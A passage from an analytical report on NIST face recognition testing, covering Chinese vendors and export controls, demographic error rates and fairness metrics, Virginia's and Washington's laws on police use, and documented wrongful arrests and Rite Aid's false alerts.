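Western companies with lower overall ranks advertised their position among Western competitors instead. Ever AI did this when it came seventh. The company later changed its name to Paravision, and Perala (2024) noted that it still tended to present itself as the most accurate Western supplier. This was a reasonable way to read the table for a buyer that had ruled out Chinese and Russian products.

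### Police customers

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named on it. It added CloudWalk in 2020. Hikvision had come first in NIST's test on press-style photographs a month before it was listed. *Select Committee Asks FBI to Stop Certifying CCP Surveillance Tech* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, quotes the department's description of Hikvision as "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. China has denied mistreating the Uyghurs.

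Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities* described a document, found by the trade publication IPVM, in which Huawei reported testing whether its equipment worked with Megvii software that included a "Uyghur alert". The document is evidence that the companies tested such a feature, but not that any police force bought it. NIST's recognition scores don't apply to the feature, because they measure how well software identifies individuals, and the alert was meant to pick out members of an ethnic group.

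In Russia, NtechLab supplied software for Moscow's street cameras, and the city's police have used face recognition to detain protesters.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and checked them against records of almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It found 28,023 contracts involving at least one of the firms. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million face images.

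### What police data did for the companies

Beraja and colleagues asked whether access to police data helped companies develop other products. A company that processes street video for the police may be able to use the footage, or software trained on it, to make a system for shops. But the work could also take engineers away from commercial products.

Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from a public security agency, such as a police department. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local government had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They then compared how many new products each group registered with the government before and after the contract. This triple-differences design uses differences over time, between companies and between types of contract. Simply comparing companies with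 and without police contracts would be misleading, because stronger companies are more likely to win them.

The table shows the estimated increase in the number of products three years after the first contract, adjusted for general trends and lasting differences between companies.

| Type of software | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
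| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

Beraja and colleagues put the differences at 20.2% for commercial software and 51.9% for government software. The percentages seem to have different baselines. Companies had released an average of 7.8 government products before their first police contract, so 2.9 more would be an increase of about 37%.

The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the difference. Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, but adjusting for this barely changed the result. The measure of data is weaker, because Beraja and colleagues counted cameras in the area and did not observe what footage each company received. They also counted products without testing their accuracy, so a company could have released more software without improving its face matching.

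### Where the exports went

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) studied sales abroad. They started with the sources of a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, then searched company websites, news reports and a financial database for more sales, and research assistants checked each one. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

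The two countries had different customers. This table gives the average number of deals per importing country, among the 100 largest economies.

| Importing country | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies are richer on average and buy more technology of every kind. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared the deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. They measured China's advantage over other exporters by the chance of having any trade with a given country. That advantage was 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI than in the other technologies.

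China's surveillance exports also leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies, by 22 percentage points relative to its other advanced exports. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 42 points. The equivalent figure for the United States was close to zero.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of greater political unrest. Their imports had not been on a different trend before the unrest, and the pattern did not appear in mature democracies or for other technologies. Beraja and colleagues took this as a sign that unrest led governments to buy. This is their most worrying finding, because crime control would not obviously explain it.

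The data come mostly from news coverage and company announcements, so they miss deals that both sides kept quiet. American companies might be more embarrassed than Chinese ones about selling to autocracies, and so keep more of those deals quiet. Leaving American exports out of the comparison between China and the rest of the world gave very similar results, but it can't correct the figures for the United States. The data also include sales to businesses and don't show how buyers used the products.

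Neither study used NIST scores. They offer another explanation for Chinese companies' success, which is that police contracts supplied data and money, and companies that won them became more likely to export. If that explanation is right, keeping Yitu out of NIST's test would have deprived it of publicity and some feedback, but not of its larger advantages. Researchers could test this by matching the export deals to NIST's tables and checking whether a company's foreign sales rose after a good result. The period covered by the deals overlaps with NIST's continuing test for almost five years.

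### The attempt to keep them out

In 2019 Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, drafted the End Support of Digital Authoritarianism Act. It would have closed NIST's test to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries that consistently violated human rights. It would also have required a government report on how foreign governments used AI for authoritarian purposes.

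Schatz's draft went to NIST for comment in May, and the South China Morning Post obtained it through a freedom of information request. In an email released with it, a NIST official said that access to the test by "foreign bad actors" would be a "recurring concern". She and her colleagues had already discussed the same issue at a Senate hearing in April. One analyst told the newspaper that the proposal would become law in some form, but it did not.

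The companies could still take part after they were blacklisted that October. The blacklist restricts what American suppliers can send them, but they can submit their software to NIST and read the published scores.

By August 2020, seven of the top ten entries in the verification table were Chinese (Biometric Update, *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). Dahua, which was blacklisted, was in the top five. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) added results for a new SenseTime algorithm in February 2021. In April 2022, SenseTime and CloudWalk, both blacklisted, led the search table (Biometric Update, *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*). The two companies still led several categories in early 2023 (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs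 in latest NIST test*).

NIST does not appear to have changed its rules on nationality. Its entry agreement of January 2021, more than a year after the blacklist, excluded no country. After renaming the test in 2023, NIST said that none of the procedures for taking part had changed, and that statement was still on its website in April 2025. The stricter entry rule of October 2026 concerns accuracy.

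In July 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China objected to a different form of approval, asking the FBI to stop certifying biometric devices from 32 Chinese companies, including Hikvision. They said certification gave the companies "the FBI's seal of approval" to use in marketing around the world. They also argued that it sent a conflicting message, since the law already barred Hikvision from federal contracts and the government had designated the company in 2021 as linked to China's military industry.

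This objection is stronger against the FBI than against NIST. The FBI certifies that a product has met its requirements, whereas NIST publishes both good and bad scores and does not approve products. But as Yitu's advertising shows, a company can present a high score as something close to official approval.

### Who gains from open entry

Grother told Wired that NIST tries to "bring sunlight and oxygen to the marketplace". Chinese entries did give the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In NIST's 2018 search test, the Shenzhen institute's SIAT-1 missed about a third fewer people at a strict threshold than Microsoft's algorithm did, so anyone who looked only at Microsoft's result would have underestimated what software could do.

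The benefit had shrunk by 2021, at least for airports. In NIST's simulation of a whole airport, IDEMIA came so close behind CloudWalk that the public would have had a very good idea of what was possible even without CloudWalk.

The companies also get free feedback. In 2017 NIST returned verification results to developers in about ten days. That April, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) included separate charts showing how often individual algorithms, including NtechLab's, falsely matched people from different countries. A company with plenty of Chinese or Russian faces to train on might find it much harder to collect photographs from every country where it hopes to sell, and NIST's charts could help it find where its software was weak. Fixing those weaknesses would protect some foreigners from mistaken arrest but would also give their governments a better surveillance tool.

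A ban based on nationality would be awkward to write. The seven Chinese entries in the 2020 top ten included the Beijing subsidiary of Canon, a Japanese company. VisionLabs, which began in Russia, was listed as Dutch. By March 2024, G42, from the United Arab Emirates, was second in one verification ranking, and Congress would have had to decide whether that country's human rights record disqualified the company too.

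NIST could instead keep the test open but limit what blacklisted companies gain from it. It could publish their error rates without their names, as it offered to do for companies in the early rounds of its child exploitation test, and stop sending them private results. The public would still learn how good the best software was. Some of the companies might then stop entering, which would suggest they had entered mainly for publicity or feedback.

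## NIST's 2019 findings on race, sex and age

The clearest public warning from the government's face recognition tests came in December 2019, when NIST reported that most of the software it had tested made more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. The rate of false positives, in which the software matches two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

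### Earlier evidence

Phillips and colleagues had already found in the 2002 vendor test that men were easier to recognise than women, and older people easier than younger ones. The gap between men and women appeared in all eight systems and narrowed with age. It remained when they built a gallery with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. They could not explain it, but suggested that men's facial hair might help the software or that women's appearance might change more from day to day.

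They did not study race, because almost everyone in their visa photographs was Mexican, but they advised buyers to estimate a system's accuracy on the people it would be used on before installing it.

The subject became much better known in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. They tested commercial software that predicts a person's sex from a photograph and found it much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Microsoft quickly made its software far more accurate for Black women by balancing the training data.

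*Gender Shades* tested software that classifies a single face by sex, not face recognition software. Recognition software compares two faces and doesn't need to determine either person's sex, so software could do badly at one task and well at the other. Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited *Gender Shades* and a similar study as evidence against face recognition, and set out to measure the equivalent effects in recognition software.

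### How NIST compared the groups

NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on mugshots, visa photographs, immigration application portraits and border photographs. It compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

Only the mugshots had race labels, and the police categories were crude. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) explains that "Asian" covered people of Chinese, Indian and Samoan origin, while "White" included Mexicans and Puerto Ricans. For the other photographs, NIST used country of birth as a rough stand-in for race. It limited this part of the study to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

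NIST used the same threshold for every group. Many academic studies had instead set a separate threshold for each group to equalize false positive rates, and then compared the misses. That method hides differences in false positives. It is also unrealistic, because a real system normally applies one threshold to everybody.

The study did not include surveillance video or pictures from the internet, so it could not show how the software would perform on people walking past a street camera. Later British tests of live systems did compare ethnic groups. Grother and colleagues also did not try to explain what caused the differences.

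### False positives and false negatives

| Comparison | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of the gap | 10 to more than 100 times | Less than 3 times |
| Region of birth, good application photographs | Highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians; lowest for Eastern Europeans | Too rare to compare easily |
| Region of birth, poorer border photographs | Not among the main results | Higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
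| Race, US mugshots | Highest for American Indians; raised for Black and Asian people | Higher for Asian people and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and the elderly | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

False negative rates depended more on the algorithm than on the demographic group. Some algorithms missed fewer than 0.5% of genuine matches, and others missed more than 10%. Better photographs reduced both the misses and the differences between groups.

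In the mugshot tests, the software missed Black people less often than any other group, but it also falsely matched them more often than white people. A police force searching with a fixed threshold would therefore have been more likely both to find a Black suspect in the gallery and to wrongly flag a Black person who wasn't in it. Grother and colleagues warned that the low miss rate might have nothing to do with race, since it could arise if less time had passed between each Black person's photographs.

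Some algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. This suggests that training data partly explains the differences between groups, since a Chinese developer probably trains on more Chinese faces. But the Federation of American Scientists describes experiments in which balanced training data still gave unequal results, so training data may not be the whole explanation.

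Some of the best search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. IDEMIA, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks all submitted search algorithms with stable false positive rates. Search software has an advantage because it can use the rest of the gallery, while verification software has only two photographs. If a new face looks fairly similar to hundreds of stored faces, search software can lower all of those similarity scores and report a match only when one stands out.

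In its announcement of the report, NIST said that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. But a buyer could not assume that an accurate algorithm was equitable, because one could rank highly for finding the right person and still have false positive rates that differed widely between demographic groups.

### Opposite conclusions from one report

Jay Stanley of the ACLU said government scientists had now confirmed that the technology was flawed and biased. A month later, Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro published *The Critics Were Wrong* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. They wrote in the subtitle that NIST's data showed the best algorithms to be "neither racist nor sexist". The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies that sell security products, cited the article in its account of the NIST report.

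The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gave the example of an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. The association acknowledged the tenfold gap but stressed that even the highest rate was only one in a thousand.

That defence is reasonable for software that compares a traveller with one passport, but weak for software that searches a watchlist. Suppose the same algorithm searches a list of 500 people of the same race and sex as the person in front of the camera. If the comparisons are independent, a white man who is not on the list has about a 5% chance of a false match, and a Black woman about 39%. An operator would probably raise the threshold to reduce these chances. If the tenfold gap remained, Black women would still set off about ten times as many false alerts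 per person scanned as white men.

NIST showed that the make-up of the gallery affects how often searches return false matches. In its example, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software's false match rate is one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. About 18% of searches for women who aren't in the gallery return a false match, compared with 0.8% of such searches for men, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

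False matches are usually between people of the same sex and similar ancestry, so adding more people from one group to a gallery increases the risk for everyone else in that group. Black people's share of NIST's mugshot collection is about twice their share of the US population. A Black person who is not in such a gallery therefore has about twice as many chances of being falsely matched as they would if a gallery of the same size mirrored the population. Better software can make each false match less likely, but it can't change the makeup of the gallery, which depends on whom the police have photographed.

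These calculations don't apply when a detective reviews the 50 most similar faces by hand, because the software returns 50 candidates whatever the suspect's race. The outcome then depends on the person checking them, and people are generally worse at recognising faces of other races than their own.

### Companies start to advertise fairness

NIST had been giving developers of verification software figures for different groups since 2017, hoping they would reduce the gaps between groups. In 2019 Grother and colleagues admitted that companies' main incentive in the test was to reduce overall misses. They planned to start publishing results in a way that would push companies towards equal false positive rates between groups.

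Some companies use these results in their marketing. In 2020 Rank One, now called ROC, promoted its software's accuracy on the group where it performed worst, as Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reported. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security advertised itself as "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives in searches.

There is also some evidence that developers have reduced demographic differences in their algorithms. Klare, ROC's chief scientist, told the Federation of American Scientists that NIST's evaluations had helped the company find and reduce certain racial differences. He has an interest in saying so, but the measurements support him. The federation looked at the 20 algorithms that performed best overall in March 2025 and found eight companies that had submitted at least four versions. It tracked three ratios of false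 positives: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and people over 65 to people aged 20 to 35.

All three ratios tended to fall for Toshiba, IDEMIA and ROC. SenseTime's gaps grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. The three companies' improvement shows that the gaps can be reduced, and it is consistent with companies responding to NIST's tables. But all eight companies had access to the same kind of results, and most did not improve on all three ratios. Those that did may have been responding to customers or bad publicity instead.

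Companies can also choose how to measure fairness. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several summary measures, including the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, and the ratio of the worst group's rate to the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. (The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product.) These measures can rank two products in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

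| False matches per million comparisons | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst ÷ best | 10 | 5 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 1.8 | 3.3 |

B looks fairer on the first measure and A on the second, although people in group 4 face the same risk with both. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure could reliably assess demographic bias. A buyer planning to scan crowds should look first at the actual false positive rate for the worst-affected group.

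### How far the gaps have closed

The March 2025 verification table still showed very large gaps between demographic groups. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the top-performing algorithm produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The false positive rate for the women was about one in 50.

That figure compares the extremes of 50 groups, some of them small, so chance may have exaggerated it. The averages for the ten best algorithms are more reliable. In those averages, West Africans had about 23 times as many false positives as Eastern Europeans, and women had 4.6 times as many as men. The gap between women and men was near the top of the range that NIST reported in 2019, so there is little sign that it had closed.

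Different cameras or mislabelled photographs could explain some of the gap between regions. Klare told the federation that his company, ROC, found racial differences of a factor of only about 1.5 in practice. His claim would be easier to judge if ROC published the data.

NIST also measures how error rates in searches differ between demographic groups. In the results it explained in December 2025, the gallery held photographs of about 350,000 adults from four regions. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery gave a false match. The table shows the rates for other women, worked out from NIST's examples.

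| Example | Compared with Eastern European women | Searches giving a false match |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian women, very uneven result | About 200 times | About 40% |
| West African women, uneven result | About 19 times | About 4% |
| Any group, fairly even algorithm | At most 3 times | At most 0.6% |

The first result is partly due to the makeup of the gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. The gallery also made the second result look smaller, because it held relatively few West African women. After adjusting for these numbers, NIST estimated that West African women's false match rate was about 60 times that of Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 4 times with another.

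A buyer can choose a product with small differences in error rates between groups, as was already true for searches in 2019, but can't assume that a modern, accurate product will have small differences. According to NIST, some developers had addressed the differences, but leading algorithms still generally spread their errors unevenly. In September 2026, Singal described the disparities in the verification results as persistent.

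The risk to each person can fall even if the ratio between groups stays the same. If false positives fall from 1% to 0.1% for one group and from 0.1% to 0.01% for another, the ratio is still ten, but each group's risk per search has fallen by 90%. NIST advises operators to set the threshold so that even the worst-affected group has an acceptable false positive rate. That used to mean missing many more of the people on the list, but with accurate modern software, a high threshold adds far fewer misses. Following the advice with such software protects people in every group from false alerts, but it also makes the scanner useful to police, as in the earlier crowd example.

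### Repairing the software or limiting its use

People who want fair treatment for the groups that the software misidentifies disagree about whether repairing it is the right goal. The case for measuring and repairing it, which draws on the work of Grother and colleagues and the Federation of American Scientists, has four steps:

1. A false match can lead to an innocent person being searched, thrown out of a shop or arrested.
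2. Unequal error rates put more of this risk on some groups, and outsiders can't detect the difference without a large test.
3. Publishing the rates leads companies to repair their software or buyers to hold back.
4. More accurate and equal software leaves those groups better off.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong. The known wrongful arrests in the United States have mostly involved Black people, although careless police work contributed to them. No shopper or local police force could measure a false match rate of one in 100,000. The third step is only partly true, because the eight companies behaved so differently.

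The fourth step assumes that people don't use the software more as it improves. The federation itself points out that more accurate systems may be used so widely that they make more mistakes in total. If the false positive rate falls tenfold but police scan 20 times as many people, the number of innocent people flagged doubles.

The opposing argument is older than the 2019 report. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein rejected calls to make the technology work better on Black faces, because that would help the state watch Black people. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that work on bias draws attention away from whether anyone should build such systems at all. Their shared case runs roughly as follows:

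1. A correct match can also harm someone, for example when police use it to identify a protester.
2. Police already watch some groups more closely than others.
3. Software that works better on those groups gives the police more power over them.
4. Arguing about error rates encourages people to treat equal accuracy as permission to use the software.

The first step is the most important, and greater accuracy can't address it. When police correctly identify a protester, it doesn't help the protester that the software works equally well on everybody.

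NIST's mugshot results suggest that the software was already good at finding Black people who were in the gallery, so reducing false matches would not necessarily help police find more of them. It would still make surveillance easier by reducing the number of useless alerts. Operators are more likely to keep a system running if it gives them fewer of these alerts than Virginia Beach's did.

There is some evidence for the fourth step. McLaughlin and Castro used the accuracy of the best algorithms to argue that the critics were wrong, and IDEMIA, in its claim about AI regulations mentioned earlier, treated similar false positive rates across groups as reassurance about the law. But campaigners can object to both errors and surveillance. Stanley called the technology biased and warned in the same statement that it could enable surveillance on an unprecedented scale whether or not it was accurate.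 The Federation of American Scientists left mass surveillance out of its report on bias but told policymakers to decide where face recognition is not legitimate.

The best reply to Hassein, Powles and Nissenbaum is that hiding the error rates would not stop police from using the software. People in the worst-affected groups would still face false matches, but would find it harder to prove that the system was at fault. Buyers could still use NIST's ordinary accuracy rankings to find effective products. The worry about helping surveillance therefore applies more strongly to those rankings than to the findings on race, sex and age, which at least gave buyers a reason to hesitate.

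There are good reasons to publish the gaps in accuracy between groups, and separate ones to limit the use of face recognition. If a city bans live face recognition only because it misidentifies Black women, a vendor can ask the city to lift the ban as soon as its software scores better, but a better score would make no difference to a ban on police using it to identify people at protests.

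## Test scores in law, and police use in the United States

In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition. By 2021, other cities had banned police use too, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Virginia Law Bans Local Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). Companies that sold the technology wanted legislators to set testing standards instead. Virginia passed a ban in 2021 and set a minimum test score in 2022.

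### Testing as an alternative to a ban

In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published *The Critics Were Wrong*, made the industry's case in *An Open Letter to Congress on Facial Recognition*. The letter's twenty-five signatories, including NEC, Rank One and two police groups, told Congress that "the best systems perform significantly better than humans" and proposed performance standards, guidance and training instead of bans.

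The letter gave no figure or source for its comparison with humans. In such studies, people usually compare photographs, as undergraduates did in the 2006 vendor test. In a police search, by contrast, the software chooses the candidates and a human then has to notice its mistakes.

Still, the proposal had some merit. NIST had said in 2018 that some companies' products should not be deployed at all, and a testing standard could have kept police from buying them. It would also have suited NEC and Rank One, which already had good scores.

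### Virginia's 98% rule

Virginia's 2021 law stopped local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. A year later legislators lifted what AP's *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology* (2022) called a sweeping ban. Under the new act, Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), a state purchasing office had to approve each product, and it could approve only software that NIST had evaluated. The algorithm also had to show:

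- "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more sets of NIST photographs relevant to the intended use
- "minimal performance variations across demographics associated with race, skin tone, ethnicity, or gender"

Virginia was the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police systems, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

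The act did not say how many false matches were acceptable or how small a variation had to be to count as minimal, so officials had to fill in the details. The Virginia Department of General Services, which handles state purchasing, set out its own version of the accuracy test in *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025). The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council described the rule differently again in its *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police.

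| Document | Where the software had to reach 98% |
|---|---|
| The 2022 act | At least one relevant set of NIST photographs |
| The 2025 approved list | At least five sets in the verification test, or three in the search test |
| The 2026 training document | All demographic groups |

The last version is much stricter than the act. Software can easily score 98% overall and fall below that for one group.

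The purchasing office repeated the act's words about minimal variations without giving a number. Under a strict reading, police might have had very little to buy, since even the best verification algorithms still had large gaps between groups in 2025.

### What the rule screened out

If Virginia had applied a 98% rule to NIST's search of 1.6 million people in October 2013, no product would have passed, so the rule would have worked as a ban. By June 2018, the best algorithm would have passed easily. A fixed score therefore allows more products as the technology improves, without another vote by legislators.

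By the time Virginia adopted its rule, many products could meet it on good photographs. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted the algorithms that were more than 99% accurate in April 2023, a stricter standard than Virginia's. NIST was then testing 503 algorithms for verification and 105 for searches.

| Task | Algorithms above 99% |
|---|---|
| Compare a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph | 233 |
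| Search 1.6 million mugshots with another mugshot | 45 |
| Search 1.6 million mugshots with a webcam picture | 3 |
| Search 3 million mugshots with one taken at least 12 years earlier or later | 3 |
| Compare an unposed photograph with one from a kiosk | 0 |

Pictures from shop security cameras usually resemble the unposed photographs more than the visa photographs. The word "relevant" in the act could have addressed this difference, but the purchasing office accepted verification scores alone. NIST's verification table had seven sets of photographs in 2025, so a product could fall short on the two hardest and still qualify.

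The search scores had a different problem because the approved list's heading refers to results with the threshold set to zero, which leave out searches for people who are not in the gallery.

Suppose detectives run 100 searches with software that just meets the 98% standard, and only 50 of the culprits are in the gallery. The software ranks 49 of those 50 first. With no threshold, it also ranks an innocent person first in each of the other 50 searches, so 51 of the 100 top candidates are the wrong person. Perfect software would reduce that only to 50. Detectives may reject many of the wrong candidates, but software with a higher score would give them almost as many to reject.

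The rule gave buyers some protection by keeping out weak products and companies that had never entered NIST's test. Amazon and IBM were selling to police in 2019 without having entered it. The rule was less useful for judging a whole service. The approved algorithms included one from Clearview AI, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists, claims to have more than 70 billion face images taken from the internet. NIST tests Clearview's algorithm on NIST's own photographs, so the score has no bearing on whether police should search Clearview's collection.

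### A permission that few police used

The Virginia State Police had face recognition software before the act took effect. In its report for 2022, the Virginia State Police (2024) named the algorithm as RankOne-014, said that NIST carried out periodic "quality assurance testing", and linked to the verification test. But that test ran Rank One's algorithm on NIST's photographs, and verification is a different task from searching a gallery. NIST had not tested the police system. The supplier also updated the algorithm automatically during maintenance. In 2025 the purchasing office told agencies to confirm with their suppliers that they were using the exact algorithm that had met the standard.

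The State Police reported no searches from 2022 to 2024 and stopped using the product in March 2024. Local police also seem to have had little interest. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had formally reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. The state then surveyed 199 local and campus departments and got 154 usable answers, in which three departments said they had used it. Two had not reported their use because they wanted to protect investigations, and the third didn't know it had to report.

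Of the 132 departments that had never considered using face recognition, 67 cited money, the most common reason, and another 57 had never thought about it. Only eight cited difficulty with the state's policy or reporting rules, so the conditions in the act were probably not the main obstacle. Departments reported their own use, and the survey was not sent to sheriffs, though they had received the approved list. Even so, the survey is fairly good evidence that legal permission and a published list of accurate products did not lead to a rush of police searches in Virginia.

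The act expired on July 1, 2026. The training document for prosecutors lists no replacement among that year's new laws. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now shows the 2021 rule again for campus police. The same expiry date applied to local police.

The State Police may be in a different position. The 2022 act created their section of the Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, so they had no earlier ban to return to. The expiry seems to have removed both their permission to use the technology and the limits on that use, including a ban on tracking an identified person through public places in real time.

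### Washington's tests of systems in use

Washington State's 2020 law requires state and local agencies to make suppliers open their services to independent testers, but it sets no minimum score. The testers can check accuracy and look for unfair differences by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. If they find unfair differences, the supplier has 90 days to deal with them, according to the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020). The testing requirement was still in the Revised Code of Washington in 2026, under *Performance differences across subpopulations*.

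The Revised Code of Washington's *Testing* (2020) also requires agencies to run their own test "in operational conditions" before using face recognition for decisions with legal effects. Such a test can show that a camera is badly placed or that the stored photographs are too old, which a NIST score can't.

The law firm Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law* points out that the law has no enforcement mechanism if an agency responds inadequately to the independent tests. Someone also has to pay for the tests and recruit enough participants.

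An earlier proposal, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 1654*, would have given test results a larger role. It would have kept restrictions on government use until independent tests of the five most widely used systems found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between groups such as races and sexes.

The outcome under that rule would have depended heavily on the size of the test. With 1,000 people in each group, a tester would usually fail to detect a difference between miss rates of 2% and 3%. With 100,000 in each group, the tester would usually detect a difference between 2% and 2.2%. A small test could therefore have lifted the restrictions while a large one kept them in place. A better rule would state the largest acceptable gap and require a test big enough to measure it.

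### Limits that ignore accuracy

San Francisco's ban has no minimum score, so better software does not weaken it. The European Union's AI Act also limits live identification by purpose. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using live face recognition in public places unless the use is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
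- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours. The ban covers only live scanning, and the Act has looser rules for searching recorded footage.

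Accuracy still matters under rules like these. Police who are lawfully looking for a kidnapped child need software that finds the child and doesn't lead them to the wrong family.

Virginia's 2022 act combined both kinds of rule. It listed 14 permitted uses, some of them broad, such as helping to identify someone police reasonably suspected of a crime. It also barred police from using a match to establish probable cause in a search or arrest warrant application, though a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. I think the restriction on warrants did more to protect innocent people than the 98% rule, because the known wrongful arrests depended heavily on what police did with a match.

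### From a grainy picture to jail

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The Federation of American Scientists describes how it happened.

Police started with a grainy picture of a hooded person whose face was partly hidden. According to the federation, nobody could expect a reliable identification from such a picture. A high score on mugshots or visa photographs would have been almost no evidence of how well the software would work on it.

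The software then proposed Gatlin as a possible match, which is weak evidence of guilt. Police should have used the match only as a reason to look for other evidence, such as phone records or an alibi. They arrested him without corroborating evidence, and it took him two years to clear his name.

A witness cannot reliably confirm a match, because the software has searched a large collection for people who look like the culprit, and an innocent candidate will probably look familiar to the witness too. In some cases, the federation reports, police have also made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to agree with the software. Under Virginia's restriction on warrants, police could still leave the match out of the application and cite the witness instead.

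In other cases, police ignored evidence they already had. They held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She couldn't pay her bills from jail, and she lost her home.

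The federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. The true number is probably higher, because police don't always tell suspects that they used face recognition.

No one can work out an error rate from the nine cases either, because there is no national figure for arrests resulting from face recognition. New York City's police made 2,878 such arrests in their first five years of using the technology, but an arrest does not prove that the match was right. The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that without more data from police, it was impossible to tell whether the false arrests it described were anomalies.

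Detroit's police chief blamed the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams on "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" rather than the software. There is much truth in this, but it is a poor defence of relying on test scores. If careless officers can turn a bad match into an arrest, a legislature needs rules for the officers as well as the software.

### Rite Aid's false alerts

Private companies can cause similar harm, and Virginia's act did not cover them. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl.

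According to the Federation of American Scientists, Rite Aid used poor photographs, trained its staff badly and put most of its face recognition systems in disproportionately non-white areas. NIST's findings on race suggest that some customers in those areas already faced a higher risk of a false match. Rite Aid added to that risk by scanning them more often.

Federal regulators later banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. They cited poor safeguards before deployment and higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The evidence of errors that led to the ban came from the stores themselves, after the harm had occurred. Rite Aid could have found many of the problems much earlier by first testing the system in a few shops with its own photographs and staff.

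### Immigration officers' phones

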